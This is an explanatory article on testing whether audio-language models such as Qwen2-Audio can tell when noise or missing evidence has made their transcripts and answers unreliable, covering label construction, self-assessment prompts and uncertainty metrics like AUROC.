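# Do audio-language models know when their outputs are unreliable? How to test it and what the tests show

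## What audio-language models do, and what knowing that an output is unreliable would mean

An audio-language model is a language model joined to an audio encoder. It takes recordings as input and replies in text or speech. People use these models to transcribe meetings, find out what is happening in a recording, and talk to a computer. The recordings are often poor because the phone was in a moving car, the speaker was across the room, or the clip stops before the relevant part. The model will usually produce a fluent answer anyway, and an answer to a misheard question reads just like an answer to one heard correctly. Researchers have begun to test, mostly since 2025, whether the model contains any usable sign that it misheard.

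### From a recording to an answer

Most of these tests use Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it processes a recording. Software resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second and converts it into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands, measured over 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder and a pooling layer then convert the spectrogram into a shorter sequence, with one vector (a long list of numbers) for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound, or about 25 per second. Alibaba built the encoder from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3. Alibaba Cloud's *Audio understanding (Qwen-Audio)* counts audio for the hosted version at the same rate of 25 per second.

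The window is 30 seconds long, so a full one gives about 750 vectors. The model truncates anything longer, as the Qwen team confirmed in reply to esab's question *Context size or maximum length of the audio* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The user had noticed because a transcript stopped after half a minute. The truncation would have been harder to notice in an ordinary answer to a question about the recording.

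The language model then takes the audio vectors and any typed text and writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far and the encoded audio a, written P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, Encoder(a)). Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (Javadi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the University of California San Diego, reports 7.76 billion parameters in the language model, compared with 637 million in the encoder. The instruction can come as text or inside the audio. If a clip contains typing noises and then a voice asking what the sound is, the model should reply that it is a keyboard.

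No step in this procedure checks whether the recording was good enough. Ten seconds of traffic produce 250 vectors, as do ten seconds of speech, and the language model continues from either. It declines to answer only when a refusal is a likely continuation, which depends on what its developers trained it to write. Other models differ in detail but share the same plan. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design as an acoustic encoder, a projector that adapts the encoder's vectors to the language model, and the language model itself.

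### Cascades

The older way to build a voice system is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a text-only model answers from the transcript, and a third model reads the answer aloud if the user wants speech. Companies still sell cascades. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* listed Deepgram's Voice Agent as a chain of the recogniser Nova-3, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and the speech synthesiser Aura-2.

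The text model in a cascade never receives the sound. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a noisy recording in which the recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", so the text model picked the wrong object and the wrong action. An audio-language model could often recover the intended command from the speech itself, but it made a different kind of error. In one case it got the action right but replaced "rap" with "rock".

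Studies disagree on whether direct access to the sound makes a system more robust overall. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, added background voices as loud as the speaker. A Whisper cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks about the content of speech, while the audio-language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), by contrast, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a newer Alibaba model, beat a cascade with nearly the same language model at every noise level, and its lead grew under severe noise. That comparison covers only one audio-language model, and the two studies differ in language, task and models, so neither gives a general rule.

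Cascades and audio-language models are also more alike than their diagrams suggest. Billa erased the directions that predict the spoken text from the internal vectors of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, another open speech model. Accuracy fell to almost nothing on every task. Erasing an equal number of random directions lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on news classification by only 6.6 points. These models seem to form something like an internal transcript and work from it. Someone checking a cascade's output can inspect its transcript, but with an audio-language model they have only the answer unless they also ask for a transcript.

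### Measuring the noise and the damage

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures the strength of speech relative to noise in decibels, so a lower SNR means noisier audio. Javadi and colleagues use the standard formula, SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖n‖), where ‖x‖ is the overall amplitude of the speech and ‖n‖ that of the noise. If the speech has twice the amplitude of the noise, the SNR is about 6 dB. If the amplitudes are equal, it is 0 dB, and if the noise has twice the amplitude of the speech, it is about −6 dB.

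Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "turn the heat down in the kitchen" and the transcript reads "turn the feet down in kitchen", one substitution and one deletion in seven words give a WER of 2/7, or 29%. A transcript that kept "heat" but dropped both instances of "the" would have the same WER, though its errors would be harmless. WER can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words that nobody spoke. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read English audiobooks, Qwen2-Audio has a WER of 1.6% on the cleaner test recordings and 3.6% on the harder ones, so it transcribes very well in good conditions.

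The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the input is a poor proxy for the word error rate (WER) of the output. Javadi and colleagues found that the noise level at which Qwen2-Audio begins to fail varies widely between recordings.

### Mishearing, and questions the recording cannot answer

An output can be unreliable because the model misheard speech in the recording. Javadi and colleagues worry that a model will extract a plausible but wrong request from a noisy recording and then confidently answer it. The answer may be correct for that request, even though the speaker asked for something else.

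An output can also be unreliable because the recording does not contain the answer. For example, a question asking for a dog's name is unanswerable from a recording of its barking, however clear the sound is. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) draw on AQUA-Bench, a test set that includes questions with too little evidence in the audio, lists of options that lack the correct one, and options that do not fit the question.

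The two cases call for different behaviour. Asking the speaker to repeat the request makes sense after a mishearing but is pointless when the recording doesn't contain the answer. The cases also need different detectors, since a measure of sound quality might flag the noisy request but will not flag the clean recording of the dog.

A model can also answer wrongly because it reasons badly about words it heard correctly. Billa looked at news items that both Ultravox and its matching cascade put in the same wrong category, and found that the transcription was correct in 81% of these cases. The correct transcriptions contained enough information to choose the right category. Any test that scores answers to questions rather than transcripts mixes such reasoning errors with failures of hearing.

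### Robustness and robustness awareness

Robustness is how well a model's output holds up when its input is degraded. Robustness awareness is the ability to tell, for a given input, whether the output is reliable despite the degradation. Here, "know" means only that something the model says, does or computes separates its good outputs from its bad ones.

The more robust of two models can have less awareness of when its answers are unreliable. Suppose two models are given the same 100 noisy questions. Model A would get 40 wrong, but it declines 36 of those, along with 4 it would have got right. Model B gets only 10 wrong and never declines. B is much more robust, but only A has awareness. A user of A receives 60 answers, of which 4 (about 7%) are wrong. A user of B receives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, with no hint as to which. Depending on how much harm a wrong answer does, B may still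 be the better product, since it gives 90 correct answers to A's 56.

### Four places to look

The most direct test is to ask the model about its own output. A tester plays a recording and asks the model whether its transcription would be correct, or shows the model its own answer and asks whether the audio supports it. The reply is the model's self-assessment. Javadi and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio usually predicts that it will succeed, even on recordings that it transcribes badly.

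A model might also abstain without being invited to, by answering an ordinary question with "I don't know" or a request to repeat. *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts outcomes into correct, rejected and wrong. In its baseline run on MMAU, a benchmark of questions about speech, sounds and music, Qwen2-Audio answered 55.6% of the questions correctly and 44.4% wrongly, and rejected none. Multiple-choice questions do little to encourage refusal, so this result alone shows little about whether the model would abstain in conversation.

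A tester can also read, from a single run, the probabilities that the model computes as it answers. The model may give its first token a probability of 0.95, or spread the probability evenly over four options. Alternatively, the tester can sample several answers to the same question and measure their semantic entropy, which is how widely their meanings are spread. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) compared such measures on audio models, alongside a score from asking the model whether the audio supports its answer.

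The last place to look is the model's internal vectors. A researcher freezes the model and trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the vectors and predicts whether the output will be wrong. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, Billa found that the loudness of a voice, and to a lesser degree its pitch, remained readable in the last layers of Ultravox. Yet erasing both lowered the model's accuracy at recognising emotion in speech, a task where they ought to matter, by only 3.1 points.

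The evidence people can examine depends on their access to the model. Probing requires the weights. If a commercial service doesn't return probabilities, its customers can examine only the model's replies and refusals.

### Ranking, calibration and acting on the signal

Suppose one of these places yields an uncertainty score for each answer. The least one can want from it is that wrong answers get higher scores than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Take five answers:

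| Answer | Correct? | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.1 |
| 2 | yes | 0.2 |
| 3 | no | 0.4 |
| 4 | yes | 0.5 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 |

With two wrong answers and three right ones, there are six pairs to compare. Of the wrong answers, answer 5 scores higher than all three right ones, and answer 3 scores higher than answers 1 and 2 but lower than answer 4. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the signal ranks more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one. When Grace and Wang asked Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal whether the audio supported its answers on AQUA-Bench, the AUROC was 0.27, which means the model tended to rate its wrong answers as better supported than its right ones.

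AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.83. Calibration measures whether the scores match accuracy: among answers to which a model gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025), which deals with vision-language models, defines calibration error as the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores are useless for finding the mistakes.

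A good score doesn't make a system decline anything by itself. Somebody has to set a cutoff, or train the model to behave as if it had one. Declining every answer in the table with a score above 0.3 removes both wrong answers, but it also removes answer 4, which is correct. This is over-refusal. A cutoff of 0.6 keeps answer 4 but lets through answer 3, which is wrong. The higher cutoff is probably fine for a music player, but not for a system that records medication doses. Ma and colleagues call a model humble if it rejects what it does not know, and over-conservative if it rejects what it does know.

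AUROC also shows that performance and awareness can vary separately in real models. On AQUA-Bench, Grace and Wang measured an accuracy of 39.0% for Qwen2-Audio and 73.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. With the probability of the first token as the confidence score, their AUROCs were 0.730 and 0.729. Qwen2-Audio was right about half as often, but its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones equally well. Phi-4-Multimodal, at 31.2% accuracy, had an AUROC of 0.510, which is close to guessing. These accuracies were measured on a question set, not under added noise, but the results make it hard to infer awareness from leaderboard accuracy.

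### Which models the tests cover

Nearly all the evidence comes from open models of roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters released between 2023 and 2026. Besides Qwen2-Audio, studies repeatedly test Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal, Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, Ultravox and, more recently, MOSS-Audio-8B. Researchers choose them because the weights are available. Some studies also test commercial models, to which researchers have less access. Billa, for example, could measure the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but could not examine its internal vectors.

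The strongest voice models of late 2026 are a different sort of system. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1.1 to developers on 19 November, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). Fortin and Schaeff's *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (2026) introduced Google's current models, Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, in September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes the predecessor of GPT-Live-1.1 as a single model that listens and speaks at the same time and copes better with background noise and silence. It can hand harder reasoning to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. As in the cascade, signs that the voice model had trouble processing the sound help the text model only if they are passed along. The evaluations that OpenAI published with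 the release cover interruptions, response times and completed tasks, but not whether the model can tell that it has misheard.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Grace and Wang found that AUROCs for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni were only 0.011 to 0.022 below those for the 7-billion version, but that is a narrow range from which to extrapolate to systems with far more training and a different design. High accuracy on clean audio also doesn't guarantee high accuracy in noise. In Billa's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best accuracy on clean sentiment questions but lost 10.2 points at 0 dB, compared with 2.6 for the cascade, though Gemini 2.0 Flash is now several generations old. Any customer could run the spoken self-assessment and abstention tests on GPT-Live-1.1 or Gemini 3.8 Live today, but a probe would need the cooperation of OpenAI or Google.

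## Degrading recordings and labelling which outputs fail

To test whether a model can recognise its failures, a tester first has to know which of its outputs failed. Recordings from real users rarely come with a correct transcript, so testers usually take clean speech that has already been transcribed, degrade it by a controlled amount, and check when the model's transcript goes wrong. Javadi and colleagues worked out a thorough version of this procedure in September 2026. The resulting labels apply only to the model tested, because another model may correctly transcribe a recording that Qwen2-Audio transcribes incorrectly.

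### Mixing speech with noise

The speech consists of LibriSpeech utterances lasting 2 to 30 seconds. The interference comes from the DNS Challenge, a collection of noise recordings, and from MUSAN, which also includes music. For some examples, the researchers add reverberation to the speech before mixing in the interference, using a room impulse response, which describes how a particular room echoes a single sharp sound.

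To mix speech x with interference n at a chosen SNR of s decibels, they scale the interference by a factor αₛ and add it to the speech:

x̃ₛ = x + αₛ · n, where αₛ = ‖x‖ / (‖n‖ · 10^(s/20))

Suppose the speech has an overall amplitude of 0.10 and the noise 0.05. For an SNR of 10 dB, 10^(10/20) is 3.16, so αₛ is 0.10 / (0.05 × 3.16), or 0.63, which makes the noise quieter. For 0 dB, αₛ is 2, and for −10 dB it is 6.3, which makes the noise about three times the amplitude of the speech.

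Only the strength of the noise changes between versions of a recording. The utterance, the stretch of noise and the room stay the same, so any new error in the transcript comes from that change.

### Searching for the critical SNR

The model transcribes each mixture, and a program compares the result with the correct transcript to get the WER. The critical SNR is the lowest SNR at which the model's WER is at or below a given threshold. Javadi and colleagues use thresholds of 0%, 10% and 30%, so each pairing of an utterance with a noise has three critical SNRs.

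They find each threshold by bisection, between −20 and 30 dB. For the 10% threshold, the search starts in the middle, at 5 dB. If the model's error rate is at most 10% there, the threshold must be lower, so the next attempt is at −7.5 dB. If the error rate is above 10% at −7.5 dB, the threshold lies between the two levels, and the search moves to −1.25 dB. Each transcription halves the remaining range, so after seven it is 0.4 dB wide, within the tolerance of 0.5 dB. Finding three thresholds takes about 21 transcriptions, whereas trying every half-decibel step would take about 100.

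Bisection works only if errors increase steadily with noise. They usually do, but a model can get a word wrong at 4 dB and right at the noisier 2 dB. The WER then crosses the threshold more than once, and the search may return a crossing other than the lowest. The researchers remove one source of randomness by using deterministic decoding, which always produces the same transcript from the same audio.

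### Four reliability classes

The three thresholds divide outputs into four classes. The last column gives the SNR range of each class for an invented pair with critical SNRs of 12, 6 and −1 dB.

| Class | WER | SNR range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0% | 12 dB and above |
| Minor degradation | above 0%, up to 10% | 6 to 12 dB |
| Moderate degradation | above 10%, up to 30% | −1 to 6 dB |
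| Severe degradation | above 30% | below −1 dB |

The researchers store the results in a "reliability label bank". Each entry holds the clean utterance, the interference, any room response and the critical SNRs, but no noisy audio. To make a training example, a program picks a class, draws a random SNR from the matching range and mixes new audio at that SNR. It avoids the 5% of the range next to each boundary, so in the example it would draw minor cases from 6.3 to 11.7 dB. Test recordings stay fixed so that every method is tested on the same audio. The researchers also keep speakers, noises and rooms separate between training and test data, so that a classifier can't score well just by recognising a room.

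Because the classes use percentages, one wrong word in an eight-word utterance gives a WER of 12.5%, which counts as moderate. A single error can count as minor only if the utterance has at least ten words. For shorter utterances, the critical SNRs for 0% and 10% are the same.

### What the filters remove

Javadi and colleagues discard pairs that would give doubtful labels. The table shows the share of candidate pairs that each filter removed for three models.

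| Reason for discarding | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | MOSS-Audio-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER of 5% or more on the clean recording | 3.8% | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| WER of 5% or more from reverberation alone | 1.6% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Critical SNRs less than 1 dB apart | 7.3% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Critical SNRs in the wrong order | 4.0% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Pairs kept | 83.3% | 88.1% | 79.7% |

The filters make the labels cleaner, but they also narrow what the test covers. As described, the 1 dB rule removes every utterance of fewer than ten words, because two of the utterance's critical SNRs coincide. This matters little for audiobooks, where sentences are long, but many requests to voice assistants are no longer than "turn the heat down in the kitchen", which has seven words. A test for spoken commands should probably count wrong words instead, or merge the minor and moderate classes.

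The first filter excludes speakers whose speech the model gets wrong even in a quiet room. This is reasonable for a study of noise, but the resulting test set contains few errors caused by accents, which in a product are as much failures as errors caused by traffic noise.

The labels also cover only transcripts. A tester could run the same search on answers to questions, but it would be less dependable with multiple-choice questions. A model that hears nothing would still pick the right option out of four about a quarter of the time, so a correct answer at −15 dB could be a lucky guess. Testing each question with several noise clips would reduce this problem.

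### Why a noise level cannot serve as the label

Qwen2-Audio's critical SNR at the 10% threshold varies widely even within each category (background noise, noise plus reverberation, and music), and the category averages also differ. Calling every recording below a fixed level such as 5 dB unreliable would therefore mislabel some recordings, though it would take much less work. The variation may arise because the harm depends on which words the noise covers. A dog's bark can ruin a sentence if it covers a surname but does no harm between two words.

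Javadi and colleagues tested how well the noise level alone predicts an example's class. Using the exact SNR of each mixture, they fitted the three cutoffs that best sorted the training examples into the four classes. For Qwen2-Audio, the cutoffs gave the correct class for 65.1% of test recordings, and for 60.9% when the speech, noise and rooms all came from new collections. A deployed system using these cutoffs would do worse because it receives the speech and noise already mixed and can only estimate the SNR.

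Using noise level to label failures also mislabels answers to questions. In *EchoDistill* (2026), severe noise lowered an open model's accuracy from 76.56% to 59.33%, so marking every answer about a noisy recording as a failure would have been wrong more than half the time.

The boundaries also differ between models, so a new model in principle needs a new label bank. The researchers tested how well an existing bank can be reused by training a classifier for one model on another model's labels. This worked well between Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. For MOSS-Audio-8B, accuracy fell by 9.7 points with labels from Qwen2-Audio and by 12.9 points with labels from Phi-4-Multimodal. Most of the mismatch was a constant offset. The researchers measured the critical SNRs of MOSS-Audio-8B on 5% of the pairs, took the median difference at each threshold, and shifted all the borrowed boundaries by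 that amount, which reduced the losses to 1.7 and 2.1 points.

### White noise, missing pieces and echoes

Many studies use white noise, a steady hiss that is easy to generate and reproduce. Some models tolerate a lot of it. *AudioJudge* (2025) had GPT-4o-Audio compare spoken responses and then added white noise at an SNR of 1 dB. Between 73% and 93% of the model's verdicts stayed the same, depending on the type of verdict, compared with the 33% expected if the noise had destroyed the audio. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni held steady down to about 0 dB and then dropped sharply. Both models also continued to perform well when the researchers silenced random pieces of a recording, up to about 60% of it.

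As recordings degrade, performance drops sooner on harder questions. In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of degradation on the same models. The table gives their results, before any remedy, on MMAR, a benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning about speech, music and other sounds. The last three columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | White noise at 0 and 10 dB | 40% or 60% silenced | One-second reverberation |
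|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 54.2% | −8.0 | −14.3 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 62.0% | −11.8 | −17.2 | −6.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 57.8% | −4.0 | −7.2 | −5.8 |

Silencing pieces of the recording lowered accuracy the most for all three models. Hiss usually leaves some of the underlying sound recoverable, while silencing removes it completely. Some of the apparent drop for the two Qwen models may come from refusals, which count as wrong answers here. Audio Flamingo 3 answered almost every question, however bad the audio, so nearly all of its drop comes from incorrect answers rather than refusals.

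*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that noise at 10 dB hardly changed overall WER, while strong reverberation raised it for some recognisers. Reverberation can also spoil a test that silences words, because echoes can carry part of a word past the silenced interval. A tester combining reverberation with silencing should therefore add the reverberation first, then silence the word together with its echo.

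When a recording is degraded enough, people cannot make out the words either. *MSI-Bench* (2026) asked models and three hired listeners to recover the words of a background speaker while a foreground speaker talked over them. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 62.5% of cases and the listeners in 98.5% when the background voice was 8 dB stronger than the foreground, but they succeeded in only 15.6% and 15.5% when it was 8 dB weaker. A voice system should ask for a repeat in both conditions, but only the first shows a large gap between the model and human listeners, which suggests that a better model could have coped there.

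### Real scenes

White noise is a poor substitute for the background sound of a real place, such as a playground. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses real recordings to build four scenes and tests 11 models on six tasks, with more than 100,000 samples in total. It adds one to four background sounds to each speech recording and scales each sound to the same energy as the speech, so one sound gives an SNR of 0 dB. If the sounds are independent, two give about −3 dB and four give about −6 dB.

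With three sounds, the SNR is about −5 dB in every scene, yet the results differ greatly:

| Scene | Sounds | WER of Qwen2-Audio | Arithmetic accuracy of Qwen3-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | none | 3.5% | 91% |
| Classroom | clock, typing, coughing, drinking | 10.0% | 72% |
| Pasture | cows, dogs, hens, sheep | 14.5% | 44% |
| Extreme weather | rain, wind, thunder, wind chimes | 24.6% | 29% |
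| Outdoors | children, birds, a stream, footsteps | 36.0% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues think that typing and ticking leave gaps in which the model can pick up the words, and that children's laughter does harm because it resembles speech. Both ideas are plausible, but the benchmark doesn't isolate them, since the outdoor scene also contains a stream and footsteps.

The effect of noise depends on the task as much as on the scene. When four outdoor sounds were added, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on spoken arithmetic fell from 89% to 4%. Its score for answering questions about spoken passages fell only from 83.8 to 67.0, and its score for recognising a speaker's gender from 91.5 to 87.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise harms reasoning more than perception, but a simpler explanation also fits these results. Mishearing one figure is enough to get an arithmetic problem wrong, whereas a passage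 often gives several clues to the answer, and any second of a voice may reveal the speaker's gender. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the model heard the figures correctly in the problems it got wrong.

In the transcription tests, Qwen3-Omni-Flash's WER rose from 5.7% with one outdoor sound to 557% with four. Zhang and colleagues found that under heavy noise, models stop following the instruction to transcribe and produce conversation or gibberish instead. Every extra word counts as an insertion. These outputs belong in the severe class, but an average that includes such large WERs is a poor measure of how well a model hears. Sorting outputs into classes, as Javadi and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

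### Cleaning the audio first

Zhang and colleagues ran four denoising programs on the classroom recordings before giving them to Qwen2-Audio, and all four made its transcripts worse. With one background sound, the WER was 4.2% on the untreated audio and between 5.6% and 12.9% after denoising. With four background sounds, it was 14.6% untreated and between 30.6% and 55.7% after denoising. Denoising probably hurts accuracy because it removes bits of speech along with the noise and leaves distortions that were rare in the model's training data.

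Denoising did not always hurt performance. On recordings with one background sound, Qwen2-Audio answered questions about spoken passages slightly better after processing with DeepFilterNet, a neural denoiser (81.3 against 78.7 without it). With four background sounds, it did about equally well either way.

Research on ordinary speech recognisers is also divided on whether denoising helps. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), a study of medical speech recognition, finds no consensus in earlier work. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites several studies in which a well-designed denoiser improved recognition, and another in which Whisper and other recognisers sometimes did better on the original noisy audio than on the denoised version. So it makes sense to measure a denoiser's effect before adding one. If a product already has one, the tester should apply it to the recordings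 before the model transcribes them, because it will change the critical SNRs.

### Commercial models and automatic judges

*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, five of them commercial, on six kinds of difficulty, including background conversation, environmental sound, poor audio quality and deliberately computed distortions. Qwen2-Audio's WER ranged from 14.6% under the computed distortions to 50.5% with environmental sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worst with environmental sound, but its WER there was 10.5%, and at most 1.5% under the other conditions for which the benchmark reports WER. The gap between the two models is large, though each condition has only 40 samples. The robustness results also lack scores for the same recordings without interference, so they show how models compare under difficult conditions but not how much the difficulty worsened each model's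 performance.

*AudioTrust* also had two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3, grade the answers from 0 to 10. For recordings with several speakers, they gave the open model OpenS2S average grades of 2.33 and 8.92. Because the graders can disagree this much, such grades are unsafe as labels of success and failure, at least until a person has checked a sample. WER has faults, but anyone who computes it from the same transcripts, with the same rules for spelling and punctuation, will get the same number.

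### Audio that has nothing to do with the question

A recording can change a model's answer even when the question doesn't depend on the audio. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave models written questions that needed no audio and attached five seconds of silence, faint white noise or everyday sounds. They measured accuracy and an influence rate, the share of questions whose answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

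On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni scored 79.15% both without audio and with silence. The influence rate was still 10.2%, but about 5% of the answers had become wrong and an equal number had become right, so accuracy did not change. Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 78.8% to 76.3% with silence and 74.4% with noise, and the influence rates were around 16%. Longer clips and louder noise did more harm, and larger models were generally less affected.

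Some of this is probably ordinary instability in borderline answers. When the researchers replaced the silence with noise, which is equally uninformative, 5.7% of the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni's GSM8K answers changed between right and wrong. An instruction to focus on useful information helped little. Taking the majority answer out of eight samples cut the influence rate for silence from 10.2% to 4.3%, but took roughly eight times as much computation as generating one.

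A model may change its answer after a tester adds noise even if it hasn't misheard anything. Before labelling the change a hearing failure, the tester can repeat the test with a few different noise clips at the same SNR and check whether the model's transcript changed too.

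## Asking the model whether it will be right

Asking a model about its own output takes less computation than the other tests, only one extra query. Javadi and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio usually predicts success even when it fails, but they counted only its yes-or-no replies. Two other studies looked at the probabilities behind such replies. One found a useful signal, but the other found hardly any on the same model and benchmark.

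### The experiment on Qwen2-Audio

The researchers added noise to speech recordings at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 20 dB, had Qwen2-Audio transcribe each version, and computed the word error rate (WER). In a separate query, they played the model the same recording and asked whether its transcription would be reliable. In the prompt, they defined "reliable" as a WER of exactly 0% and told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", without transcribing anything.

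They then sorted the recordings into bands by actual WER and calculated how often the model answered "Yes" in each band. A model that could judge its own accuracy would answer "Yes" for nearly every recording in the zero-error band and for very few others. Qwen2-Audio answered "Yes" in most cases, and often did so in bands where it got a substantial share of the words wrong.

In a two-shot version, the model first heard two examples with the correct replies. The researchers built these from 100 utterances that Qwen2-Audio transcribes perfectly without noise. The "Yes" example was an utterance at its critical SNR for 0% WER, about as noisy as the model could handle without a mistake. The "No" example was an utterance at its critical SNR for 30% WER. For each test recording, the researchers ran five queries with different examples and took the majority reply. The examples reduced overconfidence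 in some cases, but the overall improvement was modest.

### Objections to the result

The zero-error criterion is strict. A model that gets each word right with a probability of 98%, with independent errors, transcribes a 20-word sentence perfectly only 67% of the time. Such a model could judge its accuracy fairly well and still say "Yes" before many transcripts that turn out to contain one error. But the strict criterion doesn't explain why a model would say "Yes" about a recording it garbles, which is when a voice system most needs a warning.

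A habit of answering "Yes" is harder to rule out. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.97 for a clear recording and 0.80 for a garbled one. It answers "Yes" to both, but its probabilities still rank the clear recording above the garbled one. Javadi and colleagues counted only the replies, so their experiment cannot distinguish this model from one whose probabilities are unrelated to whether it will be right.

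Language models differ in whether they lean towards "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that text models lean towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some text models leaned strongly one way and some the other. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of answers that the audio does not support, reports such leanings in audio models too. The simplest control is to also ask the opposite question, whether the transcription would contain an error, since answering "Yes" to both shows a habit of saying "Yes".

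The wording of a question can also change a model's answers. Lee, Jung and Lee (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs*, asked four audio models whether clips contained particular sounds, using 12 wordings and more than 500,000 questions per model. Audio Flamingo 3 confirmed 94.2% of the sounds that were present when asked whether there was "any" such sound, but only 75.8% when asked whether the audio "contained the sound of" it. Depending on the wording, it wrongly confirmed 3.4% to 21.0% of absent sounds. Wordings that helped a model find real sounds mostly also made it report more absent ones, so they affected how readily it said yes more than how well it could tell present sounds from absent ones.

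Javadi and colleagues used one zero-shot wording, and another might have produced noticeably fewer "Yes" replies. However, the models that Lee and colleagues tested correctly answered "no" for at least 79% of absent sounds under every wording. Qwen2-Audio was not among them, but the result suggests that audio-language models can answer "no" when asked about a sound rather than about themselves.

In the two-shot version, the "No" example always comes second, just before the test recording. Earlier research cited in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that text models given labelled examples are biased by which label came last. Some of the improvement with examples may therefore come from their order. Swapping the examples in half of the queries would check this without adding any queries.

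Even with these objections, Qwen2-Audio's yes-or-no answer about whether it will be right does not work as a warning signal. The model may still contain a better signal that this answer doesn't reveal.

### Three scores for the same kind of question

Researchers can recover some of the information missing from the model's reply by reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible replies. Methods for computing these scores differ in when researchers ask the model and what they ask it.

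P(True) comes after the answer. The tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and computes

P(True) = p("true") / (p("true") + p("false"))

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.20, with the rest going to other words, P(True) is 0.75. The score can vary even if the model would always reply "true".

The tester measures P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", before the model answers. The tester asks the model whether it can answer the question correctly and reads the probability of "yes" in the same way. Javadi and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio a similar question, but they asked about a transcription and used the model's reply rather than the probability of "yes".

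In Grace and Wang's P(aud) check, the tester shows the model its answer and asks whether the audio supports it. In principle this differs from P(True), because an answer can be true without support from the recording. For example, a model might correctly guess that a barking dog is outdoors when nothing in the clip establishes where the dog is.

### Two comparisons

Kuan, Huang and Lee's *Walking Through Uncertainty* (April 2026) tested Audio Flamingo 3 and the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni. Four of its benchmarks (MMAU, MMAR, MMSU and SAKURA) test general understanding of speech, sound and music. AQUA-Bench has unanswerable questions, and Audio-Hallucination tests whether models report sounds that are absent. The researchers took each model's answer with almost no randomness in decoding, marked it right or wrong, and asked the model to verify its answer.

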